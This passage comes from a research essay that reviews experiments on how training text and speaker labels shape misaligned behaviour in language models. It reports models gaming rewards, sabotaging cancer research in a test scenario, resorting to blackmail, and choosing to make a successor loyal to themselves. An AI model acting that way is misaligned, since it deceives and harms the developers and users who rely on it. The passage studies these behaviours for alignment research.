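Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four base models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary text, and one on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. Each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action for an AI assistant in 4,174 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671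 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the 45% doesn't mean the model expected nearly half of all AIs to be misaligned. The differences between models are more informative. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while documents about misaligned AIs had a small effect that didn't. So developers can change the character a model expects an AI author to have, at least in models of this size. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a simplistic test and that they couldn't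 afford to repeat the training with different random seeds. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, researchers would also need each model's predictions for a person in the same scenarios.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters after post-training. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on documents about how Claude games its rewards. The model then gamed its own rewards more often, and the effect shrank but persisted after basic post-training. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* discusses an experiment of this kind and objects that fine-tuning on such documents makes them far more salient than they would be in the middle of a pre-training corpus, and that every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced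 the effect.

The first objection is weaker against Tice and colleagues, who mixed their documents into pre-training. Their results partly support the second, because after post-training the model with added documents about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one with ordinary text. But when they added such documents only late in training, the increase in misaligned choices lasted through post-training. Someone who wants to use a pure predictor also can't rely on the second objection, because a base model has had no post-training.

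The quality requested could affect which AI the model imagines. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that training text mostly shows today's chatbots behaving well, while discussions of superintelligent AIs concentrate on misalignment. If so, asking for a competent essay might evoke a helpful chatbot, and asking for a superhuman one might evoke a misaligned AI. The paper's claim is about training text, and no experiment on the ladder of requests has tested whether it carries over to what a model writes.

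### Changing the label on the speaker

Two experiments varied who was supposed to be speaking. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on versions of a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, although it still often misbehaved under its own name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs act in such stories.

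Researchers tested this explanation by training the base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs with good values, followed by ordinary chat transcripts. Misaligned behaviour fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about the test scenarios. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude, cut the rate of blackmail in a related test from 65% to 19%. Both results fit the explanation. However, the name comparison included only AI speakers, so it shows that a name can shift a post-trained model from one AI character to another, but not how AIs compare with people.

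In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of harmful advice, on finance or extreme sports, either as an assistant's answers to imitate or as documents to consult. They then asked it 64 questions, most of them unrelated to the advice. The share of misaligned replies was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports when the advice was presented as answers to imitate. It stayed below 1% when the advice was presented as documents.

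This gap depended mostly on asking the model to continue in the style of the bad text, since attributing that text to an AI had little effect by itself. When Liu and colleagues presented the financial advice as a log of an assistant's responses without that request, only 3.9% of replies were misaligned. Adding the request raised the figure to 52.3%. When the advice came as documents, the same request raised it from 0% to 68.0%. Several other models showed no gap between the two presentations.

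Testing the last step directly requires a measure of misalignment that is separate from the measure of AI authorship. OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations. If researchers found a similar feature in a base model, they could check whether an AI byline activates it, whether a request for superhuman work activates it further, and whether suppressing it removes the harmful content while leaving the byline unchanged.

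### Does an assistant still imagine an author?

For a post-trained assistant, it is unclear whether there is an imagined author apart from the model. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the network still predicts text, and post-training has only narrowed down whose text it predicts. They are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that philosophers have developed a similar account while asking what kind of entity such a persona is.

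The opposing view is that a post-trained model acts as the assistant, because only the model's own output determines what the assistant says next. G. and Lindsey measured very low entropy on post-trained models' own text, which fits this view. So does the evidence that these models settle on a topic before they start to write.

The two views differ on how a demanding request, such as "write something no human could write", affects the model. If the model simulates a character, the request is evidence about which character is speaking, and a more capable and less trustworthy AI may then fit the prompt better. If the model acts as the assistant, the request is a task for the same assistant that would handle a simple one, such as writing a shopping list.

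Changing what a model is told about itself won't always show whether it is simulating a character or acting as an agent. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that a model resists different interventions depending on which of its attributes it has been told it is. A simulated character would change with its description, but an agent that learned it was something else would also have reason to protect different things. The name experiment is harder to explain if the model is an agent, because being called something other than Claude gives an agent no reason to sabotage cancer research.

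A defender of that view can reply that the training was incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude 4's alignment training was mostly ordinary chat and included no examples of the model using tools on its own, as it did in the test. A model might then act as the assistant in familiar conversations and fall back on predicting a character elsewhere. If so, the imagined author should matter most for requests least like the post-training data, and a demand for superhuman work may well be one of them. Researchers could check by running the ladder twice on the same assistant, once as ordinary chat requests and once in an unfamiliar format, such as a long task with tools.
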